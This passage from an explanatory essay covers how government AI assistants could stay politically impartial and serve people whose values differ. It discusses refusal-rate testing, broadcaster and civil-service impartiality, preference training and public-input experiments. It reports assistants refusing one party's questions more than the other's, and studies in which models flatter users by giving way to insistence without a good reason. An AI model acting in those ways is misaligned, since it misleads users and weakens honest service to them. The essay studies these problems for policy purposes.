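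Rules on refusals can preserve part of the old duty. Suppose testers write 200 pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether inflation was unusually high under Biden and whether it was unusually high under Trump. If the assistant refuses 40 of the questions that could embarrass the government and 10 of those that could embarrass the opposition, the refusal rates are 20% and 5%. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so it is unlikely to be chance. People can recognize this problem without agreeing on the right answers to the questions.

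The same method would be a mistake for corrections. If one politician makes more false claims than another, an accurate assistant will contradict him more often, and forcing the numbers to match would mean leaving some of his errors uncorrected. Testers can require equal willingness to answer, but they have to judge the answers against evidence.

### Impartial officials and impartial broadcasters

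Civil servants have long had to speak for elected governments without campaigning for them. Britain's Civil Service Code, which has a basis in statute, requires officials to serve governments of any party equally well and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. Official guidance requires government communications to be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical". Under these rules, an AI assistant could explain a minister's reasons for a policy but could not call the minister's critics foolish.

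The weakness of civil service codes is that an impartial official still works for the government of the day. She can tell a minister privately that his figure is wrong, but she doesn't normally contradict him in public. America.gov gives only public answers, so it has no equivalent of honest private advice, the code's most useful safeguard.

American rules have similar limits. The Hatch Act restricts partisan activity by federal employees, and software isn't an employee. During the shutdown of October 2025, several agencies posted messages blaming Democrats. GovExec reported in September 2026 that a watchdog had decided not to discipline the agencies but had warned against "derogatory" messages. The Education Department had also changed its employees' automatic email replies to blame Democratic senators, and a federal judge ruled that this violated the employees' freedom of speech. The employees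 could go to court because the messages went out under their names. An assistant that receives a partisan instruction has no such rights, and it won't leak the instruction or resign.

Public broadcasters are a closer comparison because they produce what they transmit and are somewhat independent of ministers. The BBC owes its audience "due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so the BBC needn't give a false claim the same weight as a well-supported one. An assistant that answers the election question plainly and gives several views on the work rule would meet that standard.

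Broadcasters often find the standard hard to apply. In 2018 Ofcom ruled that BBC radio had broken Ofcom's rules in 2017 by letting Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, make false claims about climate change largely unchallenged. The BBC faced more serious consequences for the opposite failure, misrepresenting a speaker it was criticizing. A documentary had joined two separate parts of Trump's January 6, 2021 speech so that he seemed to be calling directly for violence, and the director-general resigned over it in November 2025.

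Politicians can also use impartiality duties to attack the organisations bound by them. American law requires "objectivity and balance" in programmes that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting funds. Trump accused the public networks NPR and PBS of bias, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding in July 2025, and the corporation closed. Whoever judges an assistant's neutrality will need secure funding and a fixed term, or the government can punish them for a finding it dislikes.

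Still, everyone could watch the BBC documentary again and see the edit, because a broadcaster sends the same programme to its whole audience. America.gov gave colleagues at one news organisation opposite responses on the same morning. An impartiality duty for assistants therefore requires someone to create the public record that broadcasting produces automatically. Commercial secrecy need not prevent this, since xAI published Grok's system prompts after the chatbot's trouble in May 2025. The government could withhold the rules that stop hackers and publish the rules for what counts as political, with the date of each change.

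Published instructions wouldn't reveal everything, since the models and the official pages change too. An independent body could ask the assistant the same few hundred questions every hour and publish the answers. If one had done so on September 29, anyone could have looked up when America.gov stopped naming the winner of the 2020 election, how often it refused and which other answers changed at the same time.

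## Public input and methods for serving differing values

An hourly public record of an assistant's answers would show how it treats political questions, but someone still has to decide which views a fair answer includes. Ministers and vendors both have a stake in the result, so the obvious alternative is to ask the public. AI researchers have tried several ways to do this.

### What people chose in five countries

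Developers usually learn what people want from a language model by showing them several answers and asking which they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this method captures how much people disagree. The team, based mainly at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population in age, gender, education and region.

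Participants each saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced. Most sets of answers used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression values.

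A traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, and a person's score was the average. Someone who picked five traditional answers, three balanced and two secular would score 0.35. The survival scale worked the same way.

Scores varied widely within each of the five countries, and the countries were similar to one another. Most people were near the middle, but every combination of values had many supporters. A government therefore couldn't serve its citizens' differing values by buying a model tuned to the national average.

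The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model score the answers. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably widen that range. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, so a government assistant could give two users the same facts with a different slant depending on their language, which an accuracy test wouldn't detect.

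The 41% figure excludes every occasion on which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, so counting it would have skewed the results. But many people were evidently content with what the model normally writes, and the 41% describes a range of values rather than the share of people who were satisfied.

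### Better choices for people to choose from

People can only choose among the answers they are shown. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-minded one 30%. Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by asking the model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values".

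They then tested whether this affected training. Using requests from the existing PRISM collection, they had a judge model pick the answer from each request's set that best fitted a given value. They trained Llama models on those picks and measured how often the judge chose the trained model's answers over the original's, so a score of 50% meant training had made no difference. For traditional values and one common training method, the smaller model scored 49% with ordinary answers, 56% with answers from 21 different models and 81% with deliberately varied ones. Variety within each set of answers mattered more than the number of companies supplying them.

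In that experiment, a model made the choices instead of people. The team built its public data set, Community Alignment, by showing varied answers to 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. It collected 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Half of the participants made 67 comparisons or more. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same request. Zhang and colleagues did not report training a model on these choices, so their results can't show how much the data would improve an assistant for the people who use it.

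The participants also differed from the public in ways that matter to a benefits office. All of them needed some English to follow the instructions. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Half of the French participants had at least some postgraduate education. The team built smaller groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance them by education. To learn what the claimant with the back injury wants, an agency would have to pay interpreters and go to the places where people like her already ask for help.

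### How training averages people

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, it gives each answer a score, *r*, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

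When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the choices people made.

Suppose 90% of users choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.95, and the other 10% choose A with probability 0.05. The pooled rate of choosing A is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which gives A a lead of about 1.8 points on a log-odds scale. Because each answer has the same score for all users, A ranks first for everyone, including the 10% who would choose B 19 times out of 20.

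The next stage of training exaggerates the result by shifting the model towards answers with higher scores. Engineers choose how strong the shift is. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model would write A 86% of the time at a strength setting of 1 and 99.6% of the time at a setting of 3. At the higher setting, the minority who prefer B would get the answer they want in only 0.4% of their conversations, down from half.

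Pooling also hides the existence of a minority. The same 86% would appear if every user mildly preferred A and chose it 86% of the time. Asking each person a second, equivalent question would reveal the difference, because 9.5% of people would switch answers in the divided population, compared with 24% in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, in simplified settings, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the groups but one is not. An agency that collects a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each visitor therefore lacks the information it would need to find its minorities.

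When there are more than two answers, their ranking also depends on which answers are being compared. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks each answer by how likely it is to be preferred to another answer chosen at random. This method is close to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, and favours bland answers that few people dislike.

Ranking answers by their average win rate can also move an answer up when someone adds a worse copy of it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer defending job-search rules for the sick to one criticising them. An engineer then adds a clumsier version of the criticism, which everybody likes slightly less than the original. If people always pick the answer they like better, the defence wins 60% of its comparisons. The original criticism wins 40% against the defence and 100% against its copy, an average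 of 70%, so it now ranks first although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have designed a correction that gives near-copies less weight, but somebody has to decide which answers count as copies.

### Averages, minimums and separate answers

Another example shows why the choice of rule matters. Design A puts a whole form on one page, and design B asks one question at a time. A is worth 10 to the majority and 0 to the minority, again 10% of users, who can't use it. B is worth 8 to the majority and 7 to the minority.

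| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0; B: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9 | Everyone gets A |
| Protect the worst-off | A's lowest value is 0; B's is 7 | Everyone gets B |
| Steering | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7 | The majority gets A, the minority gets B |

A has the higher average score whenever the minority is smaller than about 22% of users. Among ten people, switching from A to B takes 2 points from each of nine and gives the tenth 7, a net loss of 11. The arithmetic is correct, but choosing A on this basis means accepting many small annoyances as a good reason to shut one person out of a public service.

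Protecting the worst-off can also go too far. If B were a form worth only 1 to everybody, the rule would still choose it, and each person in the majority would lose 9 points so that each person in the minority could gain 1. A service floor is a sensible compromise. The agency rejects any design that leaves someone below a set level, then picks the one with the best average from the rest. With a floor of 5, it would choose B in the original example. If B were worth only 1, neither design would pass, and the agency would have to build a better one.

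All these sums depend on a point meaning the same to everyone, and a click on the preferred answer doesn't measure how much the choice matters to the person. Agencies have better evidence than clicks, because they can find out who finished a claim, how long it took and what people lost when they gave up.

Steering does best in the table, and it should be the normal choice when users can have different versions without affecting each other. It isn't available when one rule has to bind everyone, such as whether the law requires sick people to look for work. An agency also has only one budget for languages and formats, and it has to set a default for people who haven't chosen. Steering is also wrong when it would harm someone else. For example, a restaurant owner might like to be told that he can keep his waiters' tips.

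A vote doesn't always settle such cases. Suppose a panel is ranking spending on languages, accessibility and telephone staff. A third of its members rank them in that order. Another third ranks accessibility first, telephone staff second and languages last. The remaining third ranks telephone staff first, languages second and accessibility last. Two-thirds then prefer languages to accessibility, two-thirds prefer accessibility to telephone staff, and two-thirds prefer telephone staff to languages. One approach that Halpern and colleagues describe is to choose among the three at random. An agency can divide the money instead, but when a decision can't be divided, somebody has to make it and give reasons.

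### Principles written by the public

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked people for principles instead of reactions to particular answers. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own drafts. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

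The organisers looked for statements that different opinion groups supported, which they measured by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. For example, a large group might have 80% of the participants and a small one 20%. A statement accepted by 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one has 82% support overall, but a product of only 0.29. A statement accepted by 75% and 70% has 74% support overall and a product of 0.53, so it ranks higher. This protects a minority, as long as the software recognises it as a group. If a minority makes up only 1% of participants, the software will probably count it as part of a larger group.

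About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity more and asked for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this exercise and added it to Claude 3's constitution.

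Anthropic didn't have to follow the public's list, however. Because the process sought consensus, the list also left out the hardest questions, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, on which participants disagreed. The method works well for finding shared expectations of an assistant, such as accessibility, but helps little in deciding how the assistant should discuss welfare rules.

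### Agents that argue on people's behalf

Voting on short statements doesn't let people bargain. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then negotiate for them. The 746 participants in the United States divided a budget among four priorities on topics in AI safety. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three processes in random order.

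| Process | How it worked | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Representative agent | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated with the other four | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using four invented interviews as well | 6.1 |

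The agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on this scale. They closed 68% of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

Even "direct discussion" involved only one person. When asked to compare the agents with a discussion among people, participants split evenly. The process also affects what people learn, since participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after debating and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of the value of a public meeting comes from people hearing arguments and changing their minds, which an agent can't do for them.

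The more worrying results come from 5,947 simulated discussions in which Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by comparing the budget a simulated person wanted with the budget the group adopted. If the person wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity score of 80. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on the other four models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

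People who know these tricks could gain influence over people who don't. An articulate official could give her agent a detailed brief with figures, while the claimant with the back injury might type two sentences in her second language. A public body using such agents would have to give everyone the same model and message length, rotate the speaking order and offer the interview in Punjabi.

The choice of task also affected how much the simulated people disagreed. When Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft written policies, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as early as it could. They began to disagree when more money for one priority meant less for another. A government that consults on principles such as "be fair and accessible" should expect similarly easy approval and treat it as weak evidence of support for any particular way of spending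 money.

### When steering turns into flattery

An assistant that adapts to each user's values may end up agreeing with all of them. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object that such a system can look pluralistic across a population while each person hears only her own opinion. They tested this with conversations in which a user makes a debatable claim, gets a reply, and then insists without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Human coders judged that Claude had a good reason in only 18% of the cases where it changed its position, and GPT-4o in only 11%.

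The test was small, the researchers wrote the conversations themselves, and companies have since replaced both models. But the incentive to flatter remains. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users trusted overly agreeable chatbots more and rated them higher. An agency that judges its assistant by user satisfaction could therefore make the flattery worse while its satisfaction scores improve.

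Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that an assistant can adapt to users without flattering them. They say it should acknowledge when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out the disagreement, and change its position only for a reason. They concede that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason, and that the researchers who write the scoring rules will tend to favour their own standards. Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several perspectives side by side. That could work well when someone asks whether the job-search rule is fair, but not when they ask about a deadline and need a single date.

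The best protection for a government assistant is to let users change the language, length and pace of an answer but not its facts. An agency can test this by asking the assistant 500 benefit questions twice, adding "I'm sure I qualify" the first time and "I'm sure I don't" the second. The assistant fails if it reaches different conclusions about the same facts.

An assistant that remembers a user's values also risks pulling her back towards them after they have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people whose assistants keep a record of their values and pull them towards it. If the record moves a tenth of the way towards a person's present values after each exchange, it has covered only 65% of the distance after ten exchanges, and meanwhile the assistant is still pulling her towards her earlier values.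 This result comes from a simulation and isn't evidence about real users. But a benefits office doesn't need such a record, and can avoid the risk by asking people what they want each time.

### Categories that people never chose

A system can give varied answers and still describe people in ways they reject. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this "ontological flattening", which happens when designers turn a disputed idea into a fixed category and the people affected have no way to challenge it. One of his examples is a project that trained an image model to design inclusive public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to turn judgments on several criteria into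 a single preferred image for training the model.

The trained model did better than the original, but many comparisons were still judged neutral. "Neutral" could mean that the images were equally good, that each was better for different people, or that a picture can't show whether a street is safe. *The urban right to AI* (2026) treats neutral judgments as a possible reason for more discussion, but a training method that accepts only a winner and a loser discards them.

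A deaf woman who signs may regard herself as a member of a language minority. If a government assistant's menu lists languages on one page and disabilities on another, its designers have already classified her, and the assistant may offer her captions when she wants an interpreter. Adding more caption styles won't help. SSHRC's *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a summary of a Canadian review of AI in public services, reports a related complaint from Indigenous communities that AI-assisted services ignore their norms and values.

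Mushkani accepts that no computer system or benefits office can work without categories, and considers simplification acceptable if the designers limit its scope, explain it, record dissent and let the people affected seek changes or appeal. A public body could put these conditions into practice by publishing its categories and counting how often people choose "none of these". It could also be required to answer any proposal for a new category within a fixed time. Where a statute sets the category, as with the legal definition of a couple, the assistant has to use it but can say that the definition comes from the law.

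### Which method, and who sets the rule

Many questions to a government assistant combine law, missing facts and values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible order for handling these. Hard limits such as law and privacy come first. If a missing fact would change the answer, the system asks for it or refers the matter to a person. The system presents several positions, adapts to the user or leaves the decision to a public process only where people still disagree about values. Models did poorly at this in a small trial, where 13.7% of 364 answers to deliberately difficult prompts fully met the researchers' standard.

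The legislature and the courts set the rules on entitlement, so none of the methods for combining preferences should affect the assistant's answers about who qualifies. Preference training is especially risky here, because people like to hear that they qualify. An agency should use public feedback on these answers only to find out which explanations confuse people.

Users should decide the manner of service, since steering suits that choice. But an individual user can't decide how much the agency spends on options or what the defaults are, and averaging users' preferences would neglect small groups. The legislature should therefore set a minimum standard, and the agency should choose defaults by testing them with the people who have the most to lose. Collective Constitutional AI's method of looking for shared principles could help in drafting that standard.

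On contested values, an assistant should usually give the range of reasonable views. An independent body, created by statute, that consults a panel of citizens chosen by lot would be better suited to decide what that range includes than a majority vote, which could exclude the dissenters whose views the range is meant to cover. Neither a minister nor a vendor should make that decision. According to SSHRC, surveys are the most common way to identify public values, but experts recommend bringing people together to discuss the trade-offs.

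A panel chosen purely by lot would often miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, roughly the share of Welsh speakers in the UK, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Reserved seats would solve this but give small groups more than their share of the votes. To correct for that, the panel could let those members propose views and challenge categories, then weight votes by each group's share of the population. A full veto would be too strong, because one group could block any discussion of itself.

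The body could then test each summary on the people it describes. Suppose 84% of supporters of the job-search rule say the assistant states their view fairly, but only 46% of opponents say the same of theirs. If the two groups are the same size, 65% of people are satisfied overall, but the summary still needs rewriting. Each group would judge only the account of its own values, and neither could insist on a false statement about how the rule affects employment, because that is a question of evidence.

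Nobody elected the panel or the independent body, so the legislature should be able to overrule them, but only through a public vote on a published text. Ministers could still change what the assistant tells people about a disputed policy, but not by having somebody quietly edit its instructions.
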